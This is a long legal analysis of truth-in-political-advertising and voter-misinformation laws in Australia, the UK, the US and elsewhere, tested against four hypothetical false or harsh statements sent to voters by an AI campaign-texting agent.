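Farrell (2026), in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?*, describes one of the 2022 cases. Labor advertised that ambulance "ramping", the time ambulances spend waiting outside hospitals, was "worse than ever". Ramping was 1,522 hours in February, compared with 2,868 the previous October, so the commissioner had Labor withdraw the claim. Section 106 would not have covered this claim, because it was about a public service rather than anyone's character.

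Corrections often come late. At the 2024 Dunstan by-election, the Liberal Party withdrew a claim about a "GP patient tax" less than an hour before the polls closed, as AAP reported in *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election*. In November that year, on the eve of another by-election, the commissioner ruled against the Liberals over a claim about government fees that had already appeared on radio, flyers, posters and social media. The Premier of South Australia (2024), who as a Labor politician was not a neutral source, called the claim the Liberals' central pitch to voters. Part of the delay comes from the procedure, because ECSA depends on complainants for evidence and must then hear from the accused party. In 2022, arguments over the wording or placement of a retraction sometimes held it up for days.

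Supporters say the law's main benefit is that parties check statements before publishing them. Farrell reports research with former political staff who thought South Australian campaigns had a better tone than others, because parties check each statement and collect evidence for it first. The day before the state's election on March 21, 2026, Farrell knew of no reported objection or retraction in that campaign, though press reports may have missed some. If the law works because parties check statements first, an agent that answers a voter in 30 seconds could avoid most of the law's effect without anyone meaning it to.

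The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, adopted a similar law in 2020, section 297A of its Electoral Act. The territory first used it at the election of October 19, 2024, when it received 32 complaints about misleading advertising and upheld one, about an advertisement aimed at the politician Leanne Castley. According to the ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice* (2025), that complaint arrived late on October 1, the commissioner decided on October 17, and the retraction appeared the next morning, one day before the election. Early voting had opened on October 8.

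Several people Ng interviewed for a *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* complained about the law's delays and lack of appeal. They also objected that a misleading advertisement could run on prime-time television while the retraction appeared only on social media. The parties had not changed how they checked their claims, possibly because ACT advertisements often already cited their sources. That weakens the South Australian argument about prior checking, though one election in a small territory is limited evidence.

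New Zealand's section 199A covers false statements on any subject, but the accuser must prove much more. The person publishing the statement must intend to influence a voter and know that it is false in a material particular. They must also publish it in the two days before election day, or on election day before the polls close. The penalties include up to two years in prison. Many New Zealanders now vote before this period, so an agent could mislead them before the ban begins.

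### Bans that governments have promised

Australia has no such law for federal elections. Parliament banned untrue electoral advertising in 1983 and repealed the ban the next year, according to *Chapter 3* of an Australian parliamentary committee's report on trust in elections. The Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report* (2024) records a government commitment to legislate before the 2025 election. The government introduced a bill in late 2024, but Parliament did not pass it. The national electoral commission has shown little enthusiasm for enforcing such a law. Its acting head, Jeff Pope, argued in AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies* that voters were the best regulators of campaign material.

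New South Wales, the most populous state, has no ban either. A petition for one with more than 31,500 signatures forced a debate in the state parliament. Neither the Labor government nor the opposition would commit to a ban, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026), so the March 2027 election will probably take place without one.

Wales plans to go further. Section 24 of the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* requires the Welsh government to prohibit "false or misleading statements of fact" made to affect the election of any candidate to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The duty took effect on June 27, 2026. The Act lets ministers decide almost everything else, including whether to ban misleading statements as well as false ones, whether the ban applies to everybody or only to certain people, and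 whether it is limited to statements made knowingly or recklessly. Gwawr and Deans report in *Law to make it illegal to lie in Welsh elections passed* that the new offence will not apply before 2030. If ministers include a knowledge requirement, it will in effect determine whether an unplanned falsehood from an agent can be an offence.

### False instructions on how to vote

Australia's federal election rule on misleading voters is much narrower than people often think. Section 329 of the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* forbids printing, publishing or distributing anything likely to mislead or deceive an elector "in relation to the casting of a vote". The offence does not require intent, but an accused person has a defence if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably be expected to know, that the material was likely to mislead.

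The High Court of Australia gave those words a narrow meaning in *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), which concerned an earlier version of the section. The petitioners argued that untrue political advertisements had misled voters at the 1980 federal election. The court held that "casting" a vote means recording a choice the voter has already made, not forming the political judgment behind it. A false claim about a party's tax plans may change how somebody votes, but that person still marks the ballot as intended. Statements A and B work the same way, so section 329 does not cover them.

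The section can still apply to more than dates and polling places. During the 2022 federal election, the campaign group Advance put up signs reading "CCP says Vote Labor" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), with a tick on a ballot square. The electoral commission objected only to the tick, because it implied that a tick was a valid way to vote, and Advance replaced it with a number, as Farrell recounts. Other Advance signs showed two independent candidates, David Pocock and Zali Steggall, as secret Greens candidates. The commission found that these signs broke the rule, according to The Canberra Times' *Electoral commission backflips on Advance Australia election eve calls*. The signs could have led a voter who wanted to avoid the Greens to mark the wrong box.

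In *AEC decision on misleading Advance Australia advertisements*, Pocock (2022) complained that the ruling had taken over three weeks, by which time more than 40,000 people in Canberra had voted early in person and another 12,000 by post. The rule also doesn't cover many deceptive tactics. Most imitation how-to-vote cards are still legal in Australia, according to The Point's *Misleading advertising laws could stamp out fake how-to-vote cards* (2026). These leaflets recommend an order for ranking the candidates while appearing to come from someone else.

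Some US states have laws that specifically prohibit statements like C, the false instruction to vote on Wednesday. In Virginia it is a crime to communicate false information to a registered voter, "by any means", about such things as the date, time or place of an election. The speaker must know that the information is false and intend to impede the voter. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a fine of $2,500. Minnesota has a similar law that covers the 60 days before an election and also allows the state's attorney general to bring a civil case. These laws are narrower than general state bans on false campaign statements, several of which American courts have struck down.

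Such a case led to a prison sentence in Canada. In 2011 an automated call directed thousands of voters in Guelph, Ontario, to the wrong polling place, and a court later sentenced Michael Sona, who had worked for the local Conservative campaign, to nine months. A person had planned that deception, whereas in the running example nobody intended to keep anyone from voting. A prosecutor in Virginia would have to identify someone who had that intent.

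### The four test statements

This table covers only the subject of each statement. A prosecutor or petitioner would still have to meet the fault standard, and a campaign could still raise a defence.

| Statement | Laws on statements about candidates | Advertising laws in South Australia and the ACT | Laws on voting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false claim about a vote | South Korea; not the UK, India or Canada | Covered, if the text is an advertisement | Not covered |
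| B: false claim of a fraud investigation | South Korea, and probably the UK and India; doubtful in Canada | Covered, if the text is an advertisement | Not covered |
| C: false voting day | Not covered | Probably covered, if the text is an advertisement | Covered |
| D: harsh opinion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

New Zealand's law could cover A, B and C, but only during the short period when it applies and only if the person responsible knew the statement was false.

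As far as election law goes, an American campaign can therefore worry mainly about C, while a British one must also worry about B. Only a few places have an election law that covers A, although a false claim about a legislator's vote is probably among the easiest political falsehoods to check.

### Whether a private text counts

Leaflets and broadcasts clearly count as publications, but whether a text to a single voter does depends on the verb or noun each statute uses.

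Section 106 in the UK covers anyone who "makes or publishes" a statement, so a private message should be enough. South Korean courts understand publishing as informing many people, but they accept a statement to one person if that person might pass it on. A text message would often meet that condition because a voter can forward it in seconds. Australia's section 329 includes publication by telephone or over the internet, and Virginia's law covers communication "by any means", which clearly includes private messages.

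South Australia and the ACT are the difficult cases, because the law there covers only false statements in an "advertisement". South Australia's Act doesn't define the word, and ECSA reports that parties have begun to cite different dictionaries in disputes about social media. The word's meaning could affect a lot of campaign material. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie* (2026) reports that, in an investigation of the 2025 federal election, paid content made up only 3 percent of the ads that participants received. Most of the rest were targeted posts that looked like ordinary users' content.

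There is a good case for treating the agent's opening text as an advertisement, because the campaign pays to send the same words to thousands of people, much as it would with a leaflet. ECSA's *How to Vote Cards* guidance counts "emailing or messaging" as a way to distribute the cards. In the ACT, "electoral matter" includes anything in electronic form that is intended or likely to affect voting, according to Elections ACT's *Fact sheet*.

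A reply to a voter's question is more like what a volunteer might say on a doorstep than like an advertisement, and Farrell describes the South Australian law as leaving ordinary political speech and commentary alone. Courts also tend to read criminal offences narrowly. But unlike a volunteer's answers, the replies all come from one system that a campaign has paid for to persuade 20,000 people. No court appears to have decided whether the law covers such replies. If the narrower view prevails, the law would apply to the message that staff can check in advance but not to the replies, where statements A, B and C are most likely to occur.

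The ACT may soon change part of its definition. The *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* (2026), by a committee of the ACT Legislative Assembly, recommended adopting the federal meaning of "electoral matter", which excludes private communication with someone the sender knows. That exception would not cover an agent texting strangers, but section 297A would still apply only if the text were an advertisement.

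Even where the law clearly covers private texts, someone has to complain. In South Australia the complainant must show that the statement is inaccurate and misleading. A voter who believed the text has no reason to try, and the opponent, who does have a reason, may never see it. Retractions could work better than they do on television, because the campaign could send a correction to exactly the people who received the original statement if the vendor kept its records.

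### Implications and misleading truths

Campaigns often suggest things without stating them, and an agent trained on political writing may do the same. The British and South Australian laws both cover some implied claims. In Woolas, the judges relied on what an ordinary reader would understand. One leaflet asked why Watkins was "refusing" to condemn the extremists, and the election court read the question as stating that Watkins had not condemned them and that he knew about their threats. An agent that asked "Why won't she talk about the fraud investigation?" would therefore get little protection from phrasing the claim as a question.

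In 2018 South Australia's electoral commissioner ruled against a Labor flyer about a "secret plan" by "the Libs" because it implied that the state Liberals and their leader were involved (InDaily, 2018). "The Libs" could have meant the federal party, the state party or both, but the commissioner still found the claims inaccurate and misleading.

Election laws usually don't forbid statements that are true but misleading. Section 106 requires a false statement, and the laws of South Australia and the ACT require a statement to be both inaccurate and misleading. Australia's section 329 is the main exception because it requires only that the material be likely to mislead, but it is limited to the casting of votes. Wales could also cover true but misleading statements if its ministers decide to ban misleading statements as well as false ones.

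None of these laws requires a campaign to give voters all the relevant facts. Suppose the opponent voted against one bill on veterans' health care because she supported a more generous one, which later passed. The agent could write, "She voted against the veterans' health bill in March." This leaves much the same impression as statement A, but it is accurate, so the South Australian commissioner would have little ground to object. The UK ban would not cover it either, because it is both true and political. A vendor's filter for false statements would also let it through.

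## When the US Constitution protects false political speech

American campaigns face fewer bans on false statements than campaigns in South Korea or South Australia, partly because US courts have struck such bans down. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges have read it to protect many false statements, including some the speaker knows to be false. The amendment restricts only the government, so a phone carrier or an AI developer can still set stricter rules of its own.

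### A false claim to a medal

The leading case, United States v. Alvarez (2012), arose outside an election. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in Claremont, California, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration and allowed up to a year in prison if the claim involved the Medal of Honor. The government argued that false statements have no value in themselves, and that the First Amendment protects them only as far as necessary to avoid discouraging true ones.

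Six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, but they disagreed about why, according to the opinions on FindLaw. Justice Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four. In his view, the government may restrict speech because of its content only in a few traditional categories, such as defamation, fraud and threats, and falsehood alone is not one of them. The Act punished lying itself, without requiring the kind of recognised harm that defamation and fraud laws require.

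Kennedy therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He found that the government had not shown that false claims like this one lowered the public's respect for medals, or that the truth would be an inadequate remedy. People had ridiculed Alvarez online, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation. Kennedy wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," a remedy lawyers call counterspeech.

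Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, used a less strict test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a court decides whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits, taking account of less restrictive alternatives. Breyer thought the test suited lies about easily verifiable facts, rather than claims about religion, history or the social sciences, where punishing error may suppress valuable ideas. The Act still failed because it covered lies told anywhere, including within a family. Breyer suggested a law limited to lies that cause specific harm. Congress passed a narrower law the next year, and according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Alvarez*, it covers only fraudulent claims made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

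The split matters because, when fewer than five justices agree on the reasoning, lower courts may treat the narrowest ground among the justices on the winning side as the holding. States have argued that Breyer's ground was the narrowest. The three dissenters would have upheld the Act as it stood, so five justices were open to some laws against plain, checkable lies. Statement A, the false claim about an opponent's vote, is such a lie. A narrow ban on false claims about voting records would have a chance under Breyer's test but very little under Kennedy's.

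However, Breyer was more cautious about politics. He reasoned that a political lie is more likely than other lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution might itself change the result of an election.

### Ohio's law and the Driehaus case

Courts applied these ideas to an Ohio campaign law that banned false statements about candidates, including their voting records, if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A first offence could bring six months in prison or a $5,000 fine.

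In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken state election law. The group sued, but Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew his complaint, which left it unclear whether there was still a case to decide.

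The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2014 that the group could challenge the law without waiting to be prosecuted, because it intended to make similar statements again and faced a credible threat of enforcement. The Court noted that anyone, including a political opponent, could file a complaint, and that just having to answer one could damage a campaign. It did not decide whether the law itself was constitutional.

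The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached that question two years later. In *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (Cole, 2016), it accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law badly designed to serve that interest. The table lists the court's five objections, with a discussion in the last column of whether a new law could meet them.

| Defect | What the court objected to | Could a new law avoid it? |
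|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some complaints could remain open for six months, and even a fast one might not finish before the vote | Partly, but an early finding against a campaign would still do damage |
| No screening | Frivolous complaints went to a hearing before a panel | Yes, if officials could reject them first |
| Trivial falsehoods | A lie about a candidate's shoe size counted | Yes, by covering only falsehoods important enough to affect a vote |
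| Intermediaries | The law reached a billboard company as well as the group that hired it | Yes, by exempting companies that only carry the message |
| Poor fit | Speakers who had broken no law suffered, while some who had broken it escaped punishment until too late | Doubtful |

The exemption for intermediaries would need careful wording in a law on campaign agents. Unlike a billboard company, which displays words that someone else wrote, a vendor builds and runs the system that writes the agent's messages, so treating the vendor as an intermediary would exempt the party best placed to correct the agent.

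Ohio's enforcement record also counted against such laws. The state's attorney general, whose office was defending the statute, took the unusual step of filing a separate brief about the statute's problems. From 2001 to 2010, the commission found violations in 90 cases. It dismissed 48 after a hearing, 112 because the complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing them, and 260 for lack of probable cause. About 18 percent of complaints succeeded, close to South Australia's one in five in 2022. But in Ohio, even people who were not found in violation had faced a possible criminal referral in the middle of a campaign, while South Australia's commissioner usually asks for a correction.

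### Other states' laws

The Washington Supreme Court had struck down a comparable law before Alvarez. In 2002 Marilou Rickert, a candidate for the state senate, sent out a mailing saying that her opponent, Tim Sheldon, had voted to close a facility for people with developmental disabilities, according to Quimbee's *Rickert v. State Public Disclosure Commission*. The state's disclosure commission found that she had made false statements about his voting record. The state's court of appeals held that the statute violated the First Amendment, and the Washington Supreme Court agreed in 2007. The statute required actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but it did not require that the statement damage anyone's reputation.

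Minnesota's ban on knowingly or recklessly false campaign material about the effect of a ballot question was also struck down. Two groups that opposed school-funding measures had challenged it, and the state's lawyers relied on Breyer's milder test. Judge Beam (2014), in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, wrote for the Eighth Circuit that Alvarez did not concern political speech, and that other Supreme Court decisions required strict scrutiny for laws that regulate political speech. The Minnesota law also exempted the news media, so a false claim that was a crime in an advertisement could be legal in an editorial on the same page.

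One complaint in the Minnesota record shows how such a law can burden speakers even when they win. Supporters of a $25.6 million school bond challenged 17 statements by its opponents. An administrative judge dismissed 14 of them at the start, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process.

In October 2014, a Massachusetts political action committee published brochures accusing state legislator Brian Mannal of "putting criminals and his own interest above our families". About two weeks before the election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against the committee's chair, Melissa Lucas, and told the press that the brochures "could put her behind bars". The committee held back a radio advertisement as a result. Mannal won by 205 votes before the first hearing took place.

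Justice Cordy (2015), in *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas*, wrote for Massachusetts's highest court that the law was invalid. The court rejected the state's argument that the law only punished fraud and defamation. Unlike fraud, a violation did not require that anyone relied on the statement or suffered a loss. The law also covered statements about ballot questions and candidates' boasts about themselves, which defame nobody, and it applied even to two friends arguing in a pub. The court based its decision on the Massachusetts constitution, so the ruling would stand even if the US Supreme Court later adopted Breyer's test for political lies.

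North Carolina had a narrower law, from 1931, against "derogatory reports" about candidates. A 2020 advertisement for Josh Stein, a candidate for attorney general, said his opponent had left 1,500 rape kits untested on a shelf. The elections board recommended no charges, but almost two years after the complaint, a district attorney was preparing to go to a grand jury. In *Grimmett v. Freeman*, Judge Heytens (2023) held for the Fourth Circuit that the law was probably unconstitutional. As written, it could punish a true statement if the speaker had been reckless about its truth.

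The court's second reason is harder for a legislature to address. Even if the law covered only false statements, it singled out those about candidates that were meant to affect an election, so people could still "lie with impunity" about celebrities, business people and private citizens. The court relied on R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul, a 1992 Supreme Court decision which held that a government that may ban a category of speech, such as libel, may not ban only the part about a chosen subject. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, had defended an earlier ruling in the same case because the law was narrow and concerned libel of candidates.

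Under these decisions, a law that covers every false campaign statement is too broad, and one that covers only defamatory statements about candidates may be too selective. But each ruling binds courts only in its own state or region, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a state may ban false campaign statements in general.

### The argument against bans

The rulings share a line of argument:

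1. Political speech is at the core of what the First Amendment protects, so any ban must pass strict scrutiny.
2. Governments should not decide which political claims are true.
3. Counterspeech can correct falsehoods and restricts speech less than a ban.
4. General bans on false campaign statements are therefore unconstitutional.

Each step is open to challenge, and AI agents make some of the challenges stronger.

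It is well established that political speech deserves the most protection, but this does not mean every political falsehood deserves as much protection as an argument about taxes. Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), politicians can win damages for defamation if they prove actual malice, so the Supreme Court already accepts penalties for some deliberate lies about them. Supporters of bans on false political statements say that a lie about a recorded vote adds nothing to debate. Roberts (2013), in *First Amendment and Falsehoods in Campaigns*, complained that court rulings suggested a right to "blatantly lie" in ballot campaigns, regardless of the consequences for elections.

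Courts usually answer that the Constitution protects false political statements mainly to protect true ones, because people who fear prosecution will keep quiet about things they believe but can't prove. The Massachusetts committee that withheld its radio advertisement is an example. A language model won't withhold a true statement for fear of prison, but its vendor might respond to a statute by blocking the agent from discussing the opponent at all. Voters would then lose accurate criticism along with inaccurate criticism, so the argument still has force, although it applies to the vendor's design choices rather than a speaker's fear.

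Judges worry that officials who can punish false statements may do so selectively. Kennedy compared this power to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Breyer gave the example of officials who prosecute a pacifist for falsely claiming to be a war hero but ignore similar lies by people with other political views. Judges also doubt that officials can decide in time whether a statement is false. Cordy observed that checking even a claim about a candidate's voting record can require a close study of legislative history.

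Driehaus's case supports that doubt. Everyone agreed that he had voted for the health law, but they disputed whether that meant voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, which depended on where the law's money would go. Many attacks on voting records raise similar disputes, because a single bill may contain hundreds of provisions.

But some statements, like statement A, are easy to check, and courts already decide what is true in defamation and fraud cases, including cases about politicians. South Australia's commissioner has for decades ruled on political advertisements about subjects much more open to dispute than recorded votes. The risk of bias is therefore a good reason to distrust a vague law with criminal penalties, but a weaker reason to reject a law limited to facts in official records.

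Courts have relied heavily on the idea that counterspeech from opponents will correct false statements. In Rickert, the Washington court thought a candidate's factual blunder was "unlikely to escape the notice of, and correction by," the other side. Beam called counterspeech "the tried and true buffer and elixir".

This assumes that the opponent hears the false statement, can reach the people who heard it and has time to do so. Alvarez lied at a public meeting, and Rickert's claims were in a mailing that her opponent obtained. In the running example, suppose that 200 voters receive some version of statement B, the false claim that prosecutors investigated the opponent for fraud. If each voter has a 1 percent chance of telling the opponent's campaign, the campaign has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of hearing about the claim. But the opponent would know of only one or two messages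 and would have no list of the other recipients. To reach them, she would have to deny the accusation publicly, which would spread it to thousands of voters who had never heard it.

Minnesota's lawyers raised a version of this objection, arguing that counterspeech cannot deal with targeted messages at the end of a campaign. Beam replied that if counterspeech was too slow, so was the statute. His reply is a good argument against a law that depends on complaints, because someone who never sees a message can neither rebut it nor complain about it. It does not work against a law that would let officials inspect a vendor's records, or one that mainly makes campaigns check an agent before they use it.

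Because the agents' messages are private, a court could also prefer a remedy less restrictive than a ban. In Alvarez, both Kennedy and Breyer pointed to a public register of medal winners that would let anyone expose a false claim. The equivalent for campaign agents might be a public archive of what they send, with voters' names and replies removed. An archive would let people rebut false claims without the government ruling on the truth. If a court thought an archive would work, it would have a reason to strike down a ban, so a state defending a ban would have to explain why an archive is inadequate. Forcing campaigns to publish their messages would raise a separate constitutional question, as would forcing them to label an agent as a machine.

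Courts might not strike down every ban on false political speech. Beam wrote that "no amount of narrow tailoring" could save Minnesota's law, but other judges were less sweeping, and a careful drafter could remove several of the defects that Cole found. Laws occasionally survive strict scrutiny. In Burson v. Freeman (1992), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place.

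A state might therefore try a law limited to knowing falsehoods about official records, sent in bulk by automated systems in the last weeks of a campaign, with a correction as the only penalty. This would avoid most of the mistakes in Ohio's law, but it would still single out speech about candidates, which the Fourth Circuit would probably reject. The state might reply that R.A.V. allows a law to single out a subject when the reasons for punishing the speech are especially strong there, and that the reasons for punishing lies are especially strong when automated systems send them privately to thousands of voters. No appeals court appears to have considered this argument.

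The state would also need evidence that the falsehoods do harm. Beam refused to accept "common sense" as proof that lies change elections. The experiments with chatbots only partly help the state, because Hackenburg and colleagues found inaccurate claims no more persuasive than accurate ones. A campaign could cite that finding to argue that the agent's falsehoods changed no votes.

### What states can still punish

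A politician can sue for defamation over a false statement that damages their reputation but must prove actual malice, a standard that is hard to apply when a machine wrote the words. Some states also make defamation a crime. Heytens distinguished North Carolina's law from criminal defamation statutes that other federal appeals courts had upheld in 1995 and 2022, because those statutes covered only false information and protected everyone, not just candidates. A prosecutor in a state with such a statute might be able to use it for statement B without an election law.

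Defamation law is less useful against false claims about how a legislator voted. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case* reports that Driehaus also sued the Susan B. Anthony List for defamation and lost. A legislator falsely said to have cast an unpopular vote may lose support, but many voters would not consider the vote disgraceful.

In Massachusetts, Cordy listed the usual elements of fraud: a false statement of an important fact, knowledge that it is false, the purpose of getting someone to act on it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. A deceived donor loses money, but a voter who changes their vote because of a lie loses nothing that fraud law ordinarily measures. An agent that falsely tells supporters their gifts will go to a veterans' charity could expose the campaign to a fraud claim if someone knew the statement was false, while the same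 agent's lies about veterans' bills would not. Vendors that train an agent on donations instead of survey answers should expect less constitutional protection for its false statements.

The Supreme Court has strongly suggested that states may ban lies about how to vote. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Court struck down Minnesota's rule against political clothing at polling places because it was too unclear. In a footnote, however, the Court said that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts, but they tend to take such remarks seriously. It also fits both opinions in Alvarez, because a wrong polling date is easy to check, is not a claim about policy and can directly prevent someone from voting.

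The best-known prosecution ended without settling the constitutional question. Days before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey, who had about 51,000 Twitter followers under a false name, posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors charged him under section 241 of the federal criminal code, an 1870 civil rights law that forbids two or more people to conspire to injure anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. The court rejected his First Amendment defence before trial. In 2023 a jury convicted him after twice reporting that it could not agree, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

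In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction because the government had not proved that he entered into an agreement with anyone. Members of a private Twitter group had discussed similar images, but the group received more than 600 messages a day and only 12 were about the plan. The government did not prove that Mackey had read those 12, and he had taken the images from a public message board. The court assumed, without deciding, that section 241 covers lies about voting procedure, so the ruling does not establish a right to tell such lies.

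The need for an agreement would make section 241 hard to apply in the running example. A language model is not a person a campaign can conspire with. The campaign and its vendor are legal persons and did make an agreement, but they agreed to win votes, not to stop anyone from voting. If their agent sent statement C, which gives a false voting day, to hundreds of people, section 241 would probably not apply unless someone at each organisation knew and decided to let it continue.

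Mackey's case also shows when counterspeech can work. About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number in the images, and about 98 percent of them received an automatic reply explaining that the advertisement did not come from the Clinton campaign. The prosecution presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had stopped anyone from voting. But Clinton's staff could arrange that reply only because the images were public and used the same number. If an AI agent gave voters a false date in 20,000 private conversations, nobody outside the vendor could arrange a similar correction.

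### Whose speech it is

All of these cases involved people who chose their words. An AI system has no constitutional rights under current law, so anyone claiming First Amendment protection for its output must rely on the rights of a person or organisation.

The campaign has the most obvious claim to constitutional protection. It may hire a speechwriter or a call centre without losing its rights, and corporations and political committees have free speech rights too. The opening text that a staff member approves is clearly the campaign's speech. A federal court in California similarly treated political deepfakes as the expression of the people who made and posted them when it blocked a state law against such videos.

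The agent's replies are harder to classify because nobody at the campaign chose or even read them. The campaign can argue that it chose the candidate, the material and the purpose, and that a rule against the replies restricts its ability to campaign. But if it claims the reply containing statement B as its own speech for constitutional purposes, it would be awkward for it to tell the defamation court that the reply was not its speech.

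The developer's claim is weaker. A company that trains a general model makes some expressive choices, such as which topics the model should refuse, but it has no message about a particular congressional race. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making its own expressive choice. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, raised a similar doubt, but the Court did not decide the question.

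In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to receive political mail from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it could not claim First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, a voter may have a right to hear what a chatbot says even if no one counts as the speaker.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak with the help of AI. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that developers build models able to say almost anything and so do not communicate any particular output. On this view, the government should have more room to regulate AI for safety. Salib's argument fits a general chatbot better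 than a campaign agent, which somebody has instructed to support one candidate. It might still apply to details the agent invents, since nobody meant to communicate those.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for conversations with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son used it heavily and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

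Garcia gives little reason to expect that courts will deny campaign agents constitutional protection. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge about a product sold for entertainment, whereas a campaign agent carries a political message for an identifiable client. A judge would be more likely to start with the campaign's rights than with the nature of the machine.

The listener's right may be the most useful way to distinguish between the agent's messages. Voters have an interest in hearing harsh opinions and disputed arguments, even from a machine, but they have no interest in being told the wrong polling day. A law against messages that give the wrong day protects the voters who receive them.

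### The four test statements in an American court

Statement D is an opinion, so no American election law or defamation claim could apply to it. The brochures in the Massachusetts case were mostly of this kind, and the state's own lawyers argued that the statute did not cover them because they were opinions.

Statement A would have broken Ohio's law if someone had known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true. After the rulings in Ohio, Washington and Massachusetts, a campaign could probably send A deliberately in those states without a penalty under election law. A defamation suit is still possible in theory, but Driehaus's defeat suggests that it would rarely succeed.

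Statement B has less protection because a false report of a fraud investigation damages a reputation. The opponent could sue for defamation if she could prove actual malice. A special law against such claims about candidates could still fail in court, as North Carolina's did, even though it would punish only speech that courts can already punish under defamation law.

A state can most safely legislate against C, the message with the wrong voting day. But the Mansky footnote refers to messages "intended" to mislead, and Virginia's statute also requires intent, while the agent sent the wrong day by mistake. An American legislature could drop the intent requirement, as Australia's section 329 does, at least for a civil penalty, and argue that a wrong voting day has no value to anyone. A court might still protect an honest mistake about the date, because the plurality in Alvarez stressed that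 even defamation of officials is punishable only if it is knowing or reckless.

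## How courts outside the United States judge these laws

Courts in Europe, Canada, Australia and South Africa also give political speech strong protection, and they have overturned several penalties for false campaign statements. But most of them apply a proportionality test, which a government can satisfy more easily than strict scrutiny. A court asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable and necessary for achieving that aim, and whether its harm to free speech is excessive compared with its benefit.

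### One statute under two tests

Section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act bans inaccurate and misleading statements of fact in electoral advertisements. It survived a challenge in the Australian case Cameron v Becker (1995), though it would probably fail in an American court. Terry Cameron, a Labor Party official, faced prosecution over a television advertisement from the 1993 state election about a supposed Liberal plan to close small schools.

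Australia's constitution contains no general guarantee of free speech, but it does require the people to choose their parliament. In 1992 the High Court held that this requirement creates an implied freedom of political communication, because voters can't choose properly without information about the candidates. Cameron argued that section 113 violated this freedom. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, because a ban on misleading voters about facts supports the choice that the freedom exists to protect.

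The table compares how the two tests would treat section 113.

| Question | Strict scrutiny | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim good enough? | Yes, fair elections are a compelling interest | Yes, protecting voters' choice is legitimate |
| Does the law serve the aim? | The state needs evidence of harm, and gaps count against the law, such as its silence on news reports | A rational connection is usually enough |
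| Would something milder do? | Probably, because courts presume that counterspeech works unless the state shows otherwise | Only if the alternative would work about as well |
| Is the overall balance fair? | Normally not a separate step | Yes, because the law covers only facts and the fines are small |

The tests differ most over counterspeech. A judge applying proportionality can accept that an opponent's reply helps and still find that it reaches fewer of the misled voters than a correction from whoever made the claim. A light penalty also weighs more in a law's favor under proportionality. The Australian ruling has limited authority, however, because it comes from a state court and predates the three-step test of suitability, necessity and balance that the High Court adopted in 2015. The High Court has never ruled on section 113.

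### A forged newspaper in Ukraine

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting other people's reputation or rights. In *Case of Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights said it looks for a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons from the national courts, and a measure proportionate to its aim. The court focuses on what happened to the person who complained, so a national law can stand even when the court finds that judges misapplied it. The American rulings on campaign lies mostly struck down whole statutes.

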